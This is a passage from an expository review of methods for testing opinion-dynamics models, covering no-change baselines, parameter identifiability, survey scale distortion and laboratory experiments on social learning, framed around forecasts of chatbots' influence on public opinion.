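The held-out data should match the kind of forecast being tested. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (Thompson, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fitted rules to four-fifths of the people in a dataset and tested them on the remaining fifth, keeping all of each person's opinion changes together. This checks whether a rule carries over to new people. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (Moor-Smith and Carpentras, 2026) fitted models to early survey waves and tested them on later ones, which is closer to forecasting, but it gave each model the real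 result of one wave before the model predicted the next. A ten-year forecast gets no such corrections, so its errors can build up.

### Scoring a model against no change

How small does a model's error have to be? Moor-Smith and Carpentras point out that an error of 4.8 beats an error of 5.0, but that neither model is useful if random guessing has an error of 2.3. They compare each model with the no-change baseline:

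V = 1 − (model's error / no-change error)

They measure a model's error in each wave as the smallest average distance people would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution of opinions into the real one, then add up the errors over all the waves. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does exactly as well as predicting no change scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Suppose average support for rent caps rises from 0.50 to 0.54 between two surveys while the distribution keeps its shape. Predicting no change gives an error of 0.04. A model that predicted 0.53 has an error of 0.01, so V = 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. A model that predicted 0.60 has an error of 0.06, so V = 1 − 0.06/0.04 = −0.5. The second model got the direction right but was less accurate than a prediction of no change.

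A weaker baseline can hide this kind of failure. One comparison in *Statistical Physics Models of Belief Dynamics* (2017) used random choice of answers as the baseline. If 80% of people repeat their previous answer on a five-point scale and the rest move by one point, predicting no change has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.45 points. For people in the middle of the scale, picking answers at random has a typical error of 1.41. A model with an error of 0.9 would beat random choice even though its error is twice that of predicting no change.

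A score of about zero also needs checking, because fitting can produce parameter values that stop the model from doing anything. In a bounded confidence model, it can set the confidence bound so low that nobody influences anybody. Moor-Smith and Carpentras call this freezing, and it happened when they fitted four models to the European Social Survey.

V can be unfair to a correct model when opinions hardly change. If only one pair of people influence each other between two waves, the no-change forecast is wrong only about that pair. A model with the right rule picks a pair at random, so it will probably be wrong about both that pair and the pair it picked. One of the four models draws each person's traits at random. In simulations, it scored below the no-change forecast in 72% of runs on data it had generated with the same parameters.

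One remedy is to score the probabilities a model assigns to possible outcomes. Moor-Smith and Carpentras use the example of a fair die. The right model gives each number the same chance, although nobody can predict the next roll. Thompson and colleagues scored each model by the probability it had assigned to the opinion changes that occurred. Their baseline was a random walk, in which people's opinions change only by chance.

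Individual opinions can also be predicted only up to a point. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment by Vande Kerckhove and colleagues, who gave participants some stimuli twice. The inconsistency of people's own responses accounted for nearly two-thirds of the prediction error, so even a perfect rule could have removed only a little over a third of the error in that experiment.

### Testing the rule and testing the outcome

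In an individual-level test, researchers know what opinion a person encountered and compare the change in her own opinion with the change the model predicts. In a population-level test, they compare the predicted distribution of opinions with the results of a later survey. A forecast about AI and public opinion needs both tests, because a model can pass one and fail the other.

A model can predict the right outcome using the wrong rule. Suppose average support for rent caps rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Everyone may have moved by 0.03, as an averaging rule would predict, or one person in twenty may have moved by 0.6 after a rent increase. Both explanations fit the average, but further contact with a chatbot would move everyone again under the first and might move nobody under the second.

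Banisch and Shamon tried to connect individual opinion change to the distribution of opinions in a population, using a model in which people exchange arguments and judge them in a biased way. They had already calibrated the rule for judging arguments with experimental data on how arguments change individual opinions. In *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022), they simulated whole populations and matched the opinion distributions in their survey very closely, which most models do not do. But the close match appeared only in one region of the parameter space, where social influence and random outside noise had equal effects. The survey distributions also showed opinions at only one time, so the match leaves open whether the model can predict how those opinions will change.

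A model can also fail in the opposite way, by predicting the wrong outcome from a rule that evidence supports. One of the models that Moor-Smith and Carpentras tested came directly from experimental data on individuals, yet it did no better on the European Social Survey than models that theorists had made up. Even if a rule is correct for one encounter, predicting survey results also requires knowing how many encounters people have, with whom, and what else happens in the two years between surveys.

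Small differences in the rule for how people respond to online content can reverse a policy conclusion. In *Polarization on Social Media*, Keijzer, Mas and Flache (2024) showed in simulations that different assumptions about these responses lead to competing predictions about personalised feeds. They then estimated people's responses empirically. With those estimates in the simulation, making feeds less personalised reduced polarisation instead of increasing it. They conclude that naively predicting population outcomes from individual behaviour can mislead if modellers don't calibrate the model well enough.

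### When different rules fit the same data

A parameter is identifiable if different values would produce distinguishable data. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (Borile, Lenti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this property. A parameter is structurally identifiable if ideal data would reveal its value, and practically identifiable if a realistic amount of noisy data would.

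The man who moved from 0.2 to 0.26 shows the difference. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, any stubbornness g and weight w for which (1 − g)w = 0.1 give the same first step. His long-run opinion is

0.2 + 0.06 / (g + 0.1)

which is 0.80 for a stubbornness of 0, 0.50 for 0.1, 0.35 for 0.3 and 0.27 for 0.8. One exchange can't identify g, however precisely the researcher measures it.

After a second exchange, the researcher can in principle calculate the stubbornness, g, because the second step is 0.06 × (0.9 − g). If g is 0.3, the step is 0.036. In practice, g remains very uncertain, because misjudging that step by up to 0.01 in either direction could put her estimate of g anywhere between 0.13 and 0.47, and her long-run forecast anywhere between 0.46 and 0.31.

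The problem is harder when private opinions are unseen. In *Inferring Private Network Structure from Public Opinions in Two Layer Opinion Dynamics*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied a model in which people hold private opinions but others hear only what they say. They constructed a case with two people and two possible networks that produce identical public statements at every step. One person's words pull the other's private opinion closer in the first network and push it away in the second. A model could therefore fit the public statements perfectly and still get the direction of private influence wrong.

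Such coincidences require very particular starting opinions. Wu and colleagues prove that for almost all others, a noise-free record that is enough to determine how public statements evolve is also enough to determine the private influences, provided that everyone stays partly attached to their initial private opinion. With noise, the estimates quickly become less accurate. In simulations with 50 people and 400 short records, noise equal to 0.05% of the normal variation in opinions led to errors of about 3% in the estimated weights. At 1% noise, the errors were about 35%, although the method still got the direction of nearly all private influences right. Survey answers usually have much more than 1% noise.

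#### What people pay attention to

Researchers rarely know which messages a person noticed. Suppose a woman whose opinion scores 0.5 has one friend at 0.6 and another at 0.1. She reads only the first friend's post and moves to 0.52. A researcher who compares her with her friends' average, 0.35, will see her move away from it and may record repulsion, even though she moved toward the only post she read.

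Ignored messages can mislead in a similar way. If people at 0.2 move to 0.26 on average after talking with the AI, everyone may have moved by 0.06, or half may have moved by 0.12 while the other half ignored the AI. Under the DeGroot rule, the population's average ends up at 0.5 if the same half ignores the AI every time, but at 0.8 if everyone ignores it half of the time.

Thompson and colleagues built both possibilities into their models and fitted them to 15 datasets, including laboratory games, votes in the US Congress and trades on a prediction market. Allowing for unobserved attention improved predictions for held-out people in 14 of them. They also checked whether people close a fixed share of the gap, as under the DeGroot rule, or a share that depends on the size of the gap. Once they allowed for selective attention, ignored messages and occasional very large changes, the answer switched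 in eight datasets, to a share that depends on the gap in six and to a fixed share in two.

This is strong evidence that the assumptions around an update rule can decide which rule seems to perform best, but weaker evidence that people ignored the messages. Thompson and colleagues note that their term for ignored messages also captures other small changes, such as those caused by rounding, and that they removed cases with exactly zero change before fitting.

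### Recovering known answers

Before trusting an estimate from real people, researchers can test their method on synthetic data. They choose parameter values, simulate a population with them, and check whether the method can recover those values from the simulated data alone. If the method fails even when the rule is correct by construction, it is unlikely to work on real data.

*Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models* (Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales, 2023) compared two ways to estimate the confidence bound in a bounded confidence model with 100 simulated people. The usual one, the method of simulated moments, runs the model many times with different bounds and keeps the bound whose summary statistics, such as the average number of successful interactions, are closest to those of the data. Maximum likelihood uses a formula to calculate how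 probable the observed interactions would be under each bound, and picks the bound that makes them most probable.

The median error in estimating the bound, which could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5, was 0.040 with simulated moments and 0.013 with maximum likelihood. With complete records of opinions and interactions, the worst tenth of the estimates from simulated moments were off by at least 89% of the true value, compared with 22% for maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood also did better when the data included only successful interactions, as when a website records reposts but not the posts people scrolled past, and when the data included only rough yes-or-no signs of people's opinions.

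Better statistical methods can still give inaccurate estimates. Borile and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to a similar model, using the starting opinions and the outcome of every interaction. They estimated the confidence bound well but overestimated the speed at which people move toward each other by 10% to 15%, and longer records didn't correct this. Their explanation is that only successful interactions contain information about speed, and fast-moving people have more of them because their opinions soon become similar. When they estimated speed and confidence bound together, some settings produced a "flat valley", a range of quite different combinations that fit almost equally well.

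Researchers who use social media data often have to infer people's opinions. Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi (2020) did this for users of Reddit's political forums in *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces*, treating the forums each person took part in as a noisy sign of that person's views. They first confirmed that their method could recover hidden opinions from simulated records. But they generated those records with the same rule of opinion change that the method assumes, so the check supports the method only if that rule is right. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) notes that researchers also typically have only a few opinion samples per person and often sort posts into coarse categories such as "favor", "against" and "neutral".

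A recovery test also makes negative results more informative, because without one, a model's failure on real surveys could just mean that the fitting procedure was poor. Moor-Smith and Carpentras generated 100 synthetic datasets from each of their four models, with 1,000 people and ten waves, and fitted each model to the first five waves. When opinions changed enough, the fitted models predicted about as well as the models that had generated the data, though sometimes with different parameter values. Three of the four could still be fitted when the researchers added a little noise.

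### Survey scales distort distances

All the arithmetic so far assumes that a step from 0.2 to 0.3 is as large as a step from 0.7 to 0.8, but survey answers may not be evenly spaced. Someone who strongly agrees with a statement agrees more than someone who somewhat agrees, but nobody knows how much more. Such a scale is *ordinal*, meaning that only the order of the answers is reliable. Numbered scales have the same problem. Starnini and colleagues report that many people may treat 5 as the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10, although the midpoint is 5.5.

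Carpentras and Quayle (2023), in *The psychometric house-of-mirrors*, demonstrated the distortion with five questions on trust in science from a Wellcome Trust survey of more than 140,000 people. They made one scale from questions 1 to 3 and another from questions 3 to 5. People who scored 4 on one scale scored about 4 on the other, but those who scored 10 on the first averaged about 7 on the second.

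These differences matter a great deal for bounded confidence. With a confidence bound of 0.2, two people at 0.2 and 0.4 influence each other, and so do two people at 0.7 and 0.9, because the gap in each pair is exactly at the bound. Squaring every score keeps everyone in the same order but changes the gaps to 0.12 and 0.32, so only the first pair still interacts.

To see the effect on predictions, Carpentras and Quayle ran the Deffuant version of bounded confidence on 1,000 simulated people with evenly spread opinions, then again after squaring their scores. The average final opinions differed by 17% of the scale. That figure overstates the distortion, because this model never changes the average and squaring had already lowered it from 0.50 to 0.33 before anyone interacted. If everyone reaches consensus, a fairer comparison converts the 0.33 back to the original scale, where it is 0.58.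 The forecasts for the same people are then 0.50 and 0.58, which is still a large difference for public opinion.

The two trust-in-science scales led to final averages that differed by up to 26% of the scale in some countries. For a few countries, the model predicted that the public would end up favourable to science on one scale and unfavourable on the other. Carpentras and Quayle found differences of similar size with the Hegselmann-Krause model and with a more complex one.

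In another simulation, they made opinions follow the Deffuant rule exactly but recorded them on a distorted scale. When they put the recorded starting opinions into the correct model with the correct parameters, its predictions looked nothing like the later records. A low V can therefore come from a bad scale as well as a bad rule. Distortion puts the model at a disadvantage against the no-change baseline, because an opinion that stays the same is recorded as unchanged on any scale.

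Carpentras and Quayle suggest that researchers could agree on standard scales, or estimate the true spacing between answers along with the model's other parameters. Estimating the spacing makes the model more flexible, so its parameters are harder to identify. Their other suggestion, to derive the rule from an experiment and keep that experiment's opinion scale, is more practical for a forecaster. Parameters from an experiment that used a 0-to-100 slider are poorly suited to forecasting answers to a five-point survey question.

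### Models that explain without predicting

Many modellers would object that prediction is the wrong standard. Moor-Smith and Carpentras describe a long-standing split among researchers who simulate societies over whether models should explain or predict. A model can be useful without forecasting anything. For example, models have shown that bounded confidence is enough to create two camps, and no survey result can overturn that finding.

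This defence works for a claim about what could happen, such as the DeGroot result for a single fixed source. But "Chatbots will raise support for rent caps from 0.50 to 0.70 in ten years" is a claim about actual people. If the model behind it was never meant to predict, the forecaster has no evidence for the number. The same goes for what-if claims, such as "Support would stay at 0.50 if companies made their chatbots neutral", because they predict what people would do under a different policy. Moor-Smith and Carpentras think nobody should design policy with a model that often predicts badly.

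Forecasters should still test models that make long-range predictions. If the DeGroot rule predicts that a chatbot with a fixed opinion of 0.8 will raise average support from 0.50 to 0.70 in ten years, it also predicts a rise to about 0.53 in the first year, which a survey can check.

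## Testing the averaging rules in controlled experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who hears from whom and what each person knows at the start. With both fixed, the DeGroot rule and Bayesian updating often predict different answers from the same person in the same round, so researchers can count how often each rule predicts correctly.

### Villagers, students and two bags

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) ran a game with 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a highly ranked university in Mexico City. Seven people played at a time. Staff showed them two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue ones and the other with the numbers reversed, and picked one at random. Each player got one private clue about the bag's main colour, and each clue had a 5/7 chance of being right. Players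 guessed the colour, saw their network neighbours' guesses, and guessed again, for six rounds on average. They had a map of the whole network and a record of their neighbours' earlier guesses. They were paid according to whether their guess was right in a randomly chosen round.

Players could pass on only a colour, so the experiment tested a yes-or-no version of the DeGroot rule. A DeGroot player follows the majority among her own and her neighbours' last guesses, and keeps her own guess if there is a tie. A Bayesian player works out which clues led to the guesses she sees, allowing for the chance that some other players follow the DeGroot rule.

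DeGroot and Bayesian players can behave differently in a *clan*, a group of two or more people who each have at least as many contacts inside the group as outside it. Suppose three women see each other's guesses and have one outside contact each. All three got a blue clue, and the other four players got yellow ones. If the women follow the DeGroot rule, each counts three blue guesses (her own and her two friends') against at most one yellow, so they will guess blue forever, whatever the outsiders do. A Bayesian would realise that her friends' repeated blue guesses add no new evidence. She would watch her outside contact instead, because his later guesses partly depend on clues she hasn't seen. If she could infer that all four outsiders had yellow clues, she should switch, since four yellow clues against three blue ones make the yellow bag 2.5 times as likely as the blue one.

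Chandrasekhar and colleagues chose networks in which such disagreements between the rules would come up often. They compared four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Villagers | Students | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clan stays stuck on a wrong guess when Bayesians would have switched | 94.6% | 30.3% | 100% if all follow DeGroot |
| A player fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything she sees and more | 82.9% | 54.5% | 0% if all are Bayesian |
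| A player responds to a neighbour who can have nothing new to tell her | 93.1% | 61.4% | 0% for a Bayesian |
| A player who could already work out the majority of the clues changes her guess when DeGroot says to | 94.5% | 60.0% | 0% for a Bayesian |

They also estimated the share of Bayesians in each population as the share that made the recorded guesses most probable. The estimate was 10% among the villagers, with a standard error of 13 percentage points, and 50% among the students, with a standard error of 18 points.

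These estimates are imprecise. The villagers' 10% is not significantly different from zero, and the 40-point gap between the two populations is about 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The behavioural rates are better evidence of a difference. The students' 30.3% is more than four standard errors below the villagers' 94.6%, even though it comes from only 33 cases.

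A DeGroot model calibrated on the villagers would have fit them very well but been wrong about most of the students' clans. Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest that less educated groups may be more prone to DeGroot-like learning, but the two groups also differed in country, year and stakes. A correct guess earned a villager most of a day's wage and a student roughly an hour's pay. Two groups are not enough to estimate a correction for schooling and apply it to, say, the users of a chatbot.

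Even where the two rules agree, they don't account for every guess. In the second round, both predict that a player will follow the majority of the guesses she can see, but about 13% of the guesses in each population went against that majority.

Limiting people to yes-or-no messages can also make errors last. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that if DeGroot players could tell each other exact probabilities, a large network in which nobody has too many contacts would end up with the right answer. With only two possible messages, clans that hold the wrong answer can survive however large the network is. When they simulated yes-or-no DeGroot learning on real networks from 75 Indian villages, with clues that were right 60% of the time, an average of between a fifth and a quarter of households got stuck on the wrong answer. Two forecasts that both use "the DeGroot rule" can therefore differ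 on whether errors last, depending on whether the people in them exchange probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Stuck clans come from double-counting, the central mistake in the lock-in model of chatbots and their users. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite an experiment by Corazzini and colleagues (2012) in which people double-counted even though they could pass on exact numbers. People in groups of four estimated the average of everyone's starting signals, and in their final answers they gave too much weight to signals that had reached them by several routes. To explain the detailed results, Corazzini and colleagues suggested that people give extra weight to neighbours who hear from many others, but their experiment couldn't test this idea.

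People do better when the problem is easy. Choi, Gale and Kariv found in 2005 that behaviour in three-person networks was consistent with Bayesian learning. By contrast, Grimm and Mengel didn't show participants the network at all, and Mueller-Frank and Neri gave them limited information about it. Mueller-Frank and Neri found that most guesses fitted a "quasi-Bayesian" rule, under which a person treats each guess she sees as if it were based only on the guesser's private information. Someone who doesn't know the network can't trace repeated information to its source, so these results don't show that people are incapable of doing so. They may still be a better guide to social media than the Indian and Mexican games, since hardly anyone online knows who heard what from whom.

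*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) tested whether people who guess late in a sequence do worse when everyone can see more of the earlier guesses, as double-counting would imply. If the first player guesses "left" and the next three copy her, the fifth player sees four votes for "left" that rest largely on one clue. This happens more often in a dense network, where each player sees more of the earlier guesses, than in a sparse one. If players double-count, those late in the sequence should therefore do worse in the dense network. Fully rational players would be nearly perfect there, with at least 97% of the last eight guesses correct.

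They recruited 1,040 people online and arranged them in sequences of 40. Each player saw each earlier guess with a probability of 25% in the sparse version and 75% in the dense one. Before collecting data, they registered their measure of success, the accuracy of the last eight players:

| Accuracy of the last eight players | Sparse network | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Using only their own clue | 69% | 69% |
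| Predicted with complete double-counting | 88% | 78% |
| Observed | 78% | 73% |

Seeing less made people more accurate (p = 0.02), as the double-counting model predicted. But the model overestimated accuracy in both networks, and the observed gap between them was about half the predicted one. Participants relied on their own clues far more than the model assumes, and went against them only 37% as often as it predicts. Dasaratha and He point out that this agrees with a 2010 meta-analysis by Weizsäcker, in which people in such games gave too little weight to what others did.

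In a follow-up with 624 people, the first 32 players in each sequence saw no one else's guesses. This time, seeing more of these independent guesses helped, with 72.5% of the final players correct in the dense version and 68.2% in the sparse one. That is good evidence that repeated information, rather than the number of guesses on the screen, caused the harm in the original game.

Repetition can also be useful. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) put people in groups of eight to guess the main colour of an urn over 20 rounds. Each member drew a new ball every round, and its colour matched the urn's main colour 60% of the time. In one version, everybody saw all eight members' draws. In another, they also saw everybody's past guesses, which contained no information beyond the draws. People who saw the guesses were correct more often, even though double-counting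 should have made the guesses harmful or, at best, useless.

Participants relied on other people's guesses almost only when the draws were close to evenly split, so the majority was hard to see. Agranov and colleagues suggest that participants benefited from other people's work in adding up the evidence. This result is compatible with Dasaratha and He's because evidence arrived differently in the two experiments. In Dasaratha and He's 40-person sequences, each person contributed one clue and then left, so a few early clues could dominate later guesses. In Agranov and colleagues' urn game, everyone saw eight new draws each round, so a mistaken majority always faced new evidence.

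Seeing other people's guesses helps less than seeing their evidence. When Agranov and colleagues hid the other members' draws and showed only their guesses, people did better than they would have alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. In a game by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) in which four people guessed at a time, imitation was harmful on average. Participants sometimes needed to go against earlier guesses to avoid counting the same information more than once, but they rarely did. They would have done much better by ignoring the earlier guesses.

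Agranov and colleagues finish with a model in which people respond, with some noise, to a weighted sum of the draws and the guesses. The model reproduces all their main findings, but they calibrated it on the same data. Testing whether the same weights predict the results of the 40-person sequences would be a natural way to validate it.

### Estimating quantities in a network

The original DeGroot rule applies more directly when people exchange numbers. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a dish. Participants answered each question three times, seeing the average of their neighbours' answers before each revision. Group estimates became more accurate in decentralised networks, where nobody was much better connected than anyone else, and less accurate in centralised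 ones.

The improvement is informative because it can't happen in the simplest DeGroot model. If contacts are mutual, everyone has the same number of them, and everyone gives the same weight to their own opinion, the group's average never changes. For the average to move toward the truth, some people have to move more than others, as would happen if people with poor estimates tended to revise them further than people with good ones. A forecaster who assumes that everyone gives their own opinion the same weight would miss this effect.

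*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants in total. It found that whether a central source helps or hurts depends on how people's initial estimates are distributed, and not on the shape of the network alone. This is a reason not to conclude yet, from the result for centralised networks, that a chatbot consulted by millions of people will hurt, even though it is about as central as a source can be.

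### Is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule validated?

Modellers who choose the Friedkin-Johnsen rule often justify it by citing experiments that tested it. *Countering Election Sway* (2025), for example, repeats a statement by Friedkin and Bullo that no other framework has gone through a consistent series of tests on human subjects. Whether these experiments support a forecast depends on what the experimenters measured and when they measured it.

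*A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) reports an experiment with 30 groups of four students at a US university. Each group discussed 15 "choice dilemmas". A member's opinion on a dilemma was the lowest chance of success, from 0 to 100, at which she would choose a risky option with a large reward over a safe one with a small reward. There was no right answer. Members wrote down their opinions privately, talked until their opinions had settled, which typically took 11 minutes, and reported their final opinions. Each then divided 100 units among herself and the other three to show how much each person had influenced her opinion.

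Dividing those units by 100 gave the table of weights W. The share each person kept for herself also served as her stubbornness, gᵢ, in the Friedkin-Johnsen formula, so gᵢ = wᵢᵢ.

Friedkin and colleagues applied the formula to the starting opinions until they stopped changing, then compared the results with the 1,800 actual final opinions. The correlation was 0.87 for final opinions and 0.81 for changes in opinion. The second figure is more impressive because a model that gets the changes wrong can still predict final opinions well if they are close to the starting ones.

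However, a correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors. This one would still have been 0.81 if the model had predicted changes only half as large, so we can't convert it into a score against the no-change baseline. The rule as measured here also seems to have slightly underestimated how far people moved. Among people with the same starting opinion, those whom the model expected to move 10 points further ended up about 11.6 points further along.

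#### Weights reported afterwards

Friedkin and colleagues say they made their predictions "with no fitting", and they didn't adjust any number to improve the match. But participants reported the weights after the discussion, when they already knew their final opinions.

Suppose a woman starts at 40, talks with a man who stays at 80 throughout, and finishes at 70. When she has to divide up 100 units of influence, she can see that she moved three-quarters of the way toward him, so she gives him 75 and keeps 25. The formula then predicts a final opinion of 68, which is very close because her answer about influence already largely reflects how far she moved. The prediction would be just as close if a single good argument had changed her mind all at once, with no averaging.

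This makes the test something between a fit and a prediction. The formula could still have failed, since participants could have reported weights that made no sense when combined, and in a group of four it also has to get the indirect influence right. The test supports the claim that repeated averaging with an anchor gives roughly the right final opinions if we know how much influence people say they had on each other, but a forecaster needs those weights beforehand.

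A stricter test would use the weights from a group's early discussions to predict opinions in later ones. The same experiment suggests this would be difficult, because the weights changed. Friedkin and colleagues found that people whose starting opinions had carried more weight in earlier discussions held on to their opinions more firmly in the next one, and that this link grew stronger over the 15 issues. The forecast about AI editing treats stubbornness as a fixed trait of each user, but in these groups it was partly a product of recent experience.

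Asking about influence 15 times may also have made participants more aware of who was winning. *The friendship paradox* (2026), an experiment on 20-person networks, did not ask participants what they believed about the group's average behaviour because of a similar concern that the question could draw attention to that average and change their choices.

In *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (2017), Friedkin and Bullo applied the model to questions with a right answer. Earlier experiments had given mixed results on when groups agree on the truth and when they abandon it. Friedkin and Bullo conclude that the model "substantially clarifies" how truth wins. This extends the range of discussions the model can explain, but it doesn't provide a stubbornness value for people who haven't had the discussion yet.

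It is therefore too strong to call the rule "empirically validated" as AI forecasters use it. The experiments give forecasters a reason to include an anchor, since most groups don't behave as if their starting opinions no longer mattered. But they don't provide the value of stubbornness that the forecast about AI editing depends on.

### From small groups to AI forecasts

All of these experiments ended within minutes or hours. Players in the bag and urn games had no reason beyond money to care which colour was right, and they learned about it only through the game. Someone with a view on rent control may have held it for years and may belong to a party that shares it, and she earns nothing for being accurate. Her stubbornness could be far higher than a student's in a choice dilemma, or lower if she has never thought much about the subject.

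Comparing people with Bayesians also requires a question with a right answer, so most of this evidence concerns beliefs rather than preferences. The choice-dilemma experiments measure something closer to preferences, but their participants talked face to face in groups of four, some under pressure to reach consensus.

The sources in these experiments were also human. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* notes that most research on social influence looks at influence from other people. In the bag game, players knew that everyone's clue was equally reliable. A chatbot user has to judge how much the system knows and how it is biased, so no experiment between equals can show how much weight she will give it.

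Double-counting is the finding most likely to carry over to chatbots, because a popular chatbot gives similar answers to people who then talk to each other. The person in the earlier example is 50% sure that rent caps don't slow building, and one endorsement by the chatbot should raise that to 60%. If she hears the claim from five friends and knows they all got it from the same chatbot, she should still be 60% sure. If she counts them as five independent sources, she becomes 88% sure. Dasaratha and He's participants would probably have landed in between, since they double-counted but were also reluctant to follow others. A forecaster can use 60% and 88% as the ends of a range, but experiments on how people learn from each other don't show where in that range a chatbot's users would fall.

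## Testing whether people ignore or reject distant opinions

Under averaging rules, the weight a person gives a contact doesn't depend on how much they disagree. Under bounded confidence, people ignore opinions too far from their own. Some models add repulsion, where people move away from such opinions. The choice of rule can reverse a forecast, as it did in Rodrigo's simulations of an AI that averages everyone's opinions.

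### Three curves

Experimenters can compare these rules by showing people opinions at different distances from their own and measuring how far their views move. Let d be the starting distance on a scale from 0 to 1, and s the shift toward the source's opinion, which is negative if the person moves away.

- Averaging predicts a straight line, s = wd, where w is the weight on the source.
- Bounded confidence predicts s = wd up to the bound ε and no shift beyond it. If people have different bounds, their average shift rises with distance and then falls toward zero.
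- Repulsion predicts a curve that rises, falls and turns negative. Keijzer and colleagues write it as s = αd(1 − γd), where α is the persuasiveness of the message and γ sets how quickly distance weakens it. If γ is 0, this is plain averaging. If γ is above 1, people move away from any source farther than 1/γ.

With w and α at 0.3, ε at 0.4 and γ at 2, the predicted shifts are:

| Starting distance | Averaging | Bounded confidence | Repulsion |
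|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.22 |

The three rules differ most at large distances, where repulsion is also hardest to observe. Two opinions can be 0.9 apart only if each is within 0.1 of an end of the scale, which leaves no room to record a shift of −0.22. Keijzer and colleagues therefore treat an answer at the end of the scale as a possible sign of a more extreme opinion.

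### The Groningen experiments

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, compared these curves in two experiments at the University of Groningen. In Study 1, 89 sociology students rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. A computer then showed them another person's opinion on one issue, with no name, argument or group label, and asked for their own opinion again. Each student repeated this with several other people's opinions, for a total of 617 exposures across all students.

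The shift toward the source grew linearly with distance, with a slope of 0.34 and a small, statistically insignificant curvature term. According to the fitted equation, students moved about 10 points toward a source 50 points away and 19 points toward one 90 points away. Students who already agreed with the source moved about 4 points away on average, but random changes alone could produce this, because someone who agrees exactly can't move any closer.

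Study 2 paired 100 students from all faculties for 850 live interactions. In about half of these, the researchers first tried to make students dislike their partners by telling them when a partner studied a different subject, had betrayed them in a cooperation game, or had sent them a stigmatising message. Students then saw their partner's opinion and exchanged persuasive messages.

| Interactions | Moved toward partner | No change | Moved away |
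|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing the opinion, no manipulation | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| After seeing the opinion, disliking manipulation | 33% | 58% | 9% |
| After the messages too, no manipulation | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| After the messages too, disliking manipulation | 54% | 37% | 9% |

The manipulation made no detectable difference to how often people moved away. But it was weak, lowering the average liking score only from 60 to 57 on a scale where 50 is neutral, so the result is better evidence about a small drop in liking than about hostility.

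Without the manipulation, the fitted shift in Study 2 was about 6 points at a distance of 30, 7 points at 50 and 13 points at 75. The curve flattened in the middle but did not fall to zero or turn negative.

Bounded confidence also predicts that more people will keep their opinions unchanged as the distance between opinions grows. In Study 2, 75% of students in the closest quarter of cases didn't change their opinions, compared with about 51% in the second quarter and 51% in the farther half. The figure for close pairs may be high partly because they had little room to move closer. The matching figures at middle and large distances are better evidence against a confidence bound.

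Rules with fixed weights, including plain averaging, also have trouble explaining why most students didn't move at all after seeing their partner's opinion. The average shift came from a minority who moved much further, rather than from everyone applying the same weight.

The second stimulus also moved people less than the first. The DeGroot rule predicts some decline because the gap has already shrunk. With a weight of 0.34, the second shift would be 66% as large as the first. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule predicts a steeper decline. But Takács and colleagues describe the second shifts in the disliking condition as far smaller than the first, and argue that this casts doubt on constant weights. A forecaster who multiplies the effect of one exposure by the number of exposures will therefore probably predict too much change.

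### What a straight line can hide

A straight line for the average doesn't mean that each person follows one. Suppose everyone has a confidence bound, and the bounds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At distance d, only a share 1 − d of people will listen, so the average shift is

s = wd(1 − d)

This curve peaks at a distance of 0.5 and returns to zero at 1. If we choose w to match the 10-point shift that Study 1 found at a distance of 50, the predicted shift at 90 is less than 4 points, but the fitted shift was 19. The results are strong evidence against this spread of bounds.

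These results aren't evidence against a minority who ignore distant opinions. Suppose everyone moves 42.5% of the way toward a source, except that 20% of people ignore any source more than 20 points away. The average slope beyond 20 points is then 0.34, as in Study 1. The only visible sign of the minority would be a 1.7-point drop in the average shift at a distance of 20. Individual shifts in Study 1 varied around the fitted line by about 13 points, so the drop would be easy to miss.

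That minority would still affect a long-run forecast. If people start evenly spread from 0 to 1 and listen only to the chatbot fixed at 0.8, everyone ends at 0.8 under plain averaging. If 20% of people instead ignore opinions more than 0.2 from their own, those among them who start below 0.6 never move, and the public's average ends at 0.74. If half of people do this, the average ends at 0.65.

Measurement error can also create a straight-line relationship between opinion change and distance from the source. If a student's true opinion is 40 but she carelessly answers 30, she looks farther from a source at 80 than she is. If she later answers 40, she seems to have moved toward the source. Neither Groningen study had a comparison group that answered twice without seeing anyone's opinion. If a fifth of the variation in first answers were noise, and sources' opinions varied as much as students'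 did, noise alone would give a slope of about 0.1.

In Study 2, about 80% of the people who moved after the first stimulus moved toward the source. Noise alone would produce only about 57%, assuming bell-shaped distributions, so it can't explain the whole result. But the 0.34 may overstate how much influence the sources had.

Online data don't solve the problem. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, for example, looks at whom people interact with.

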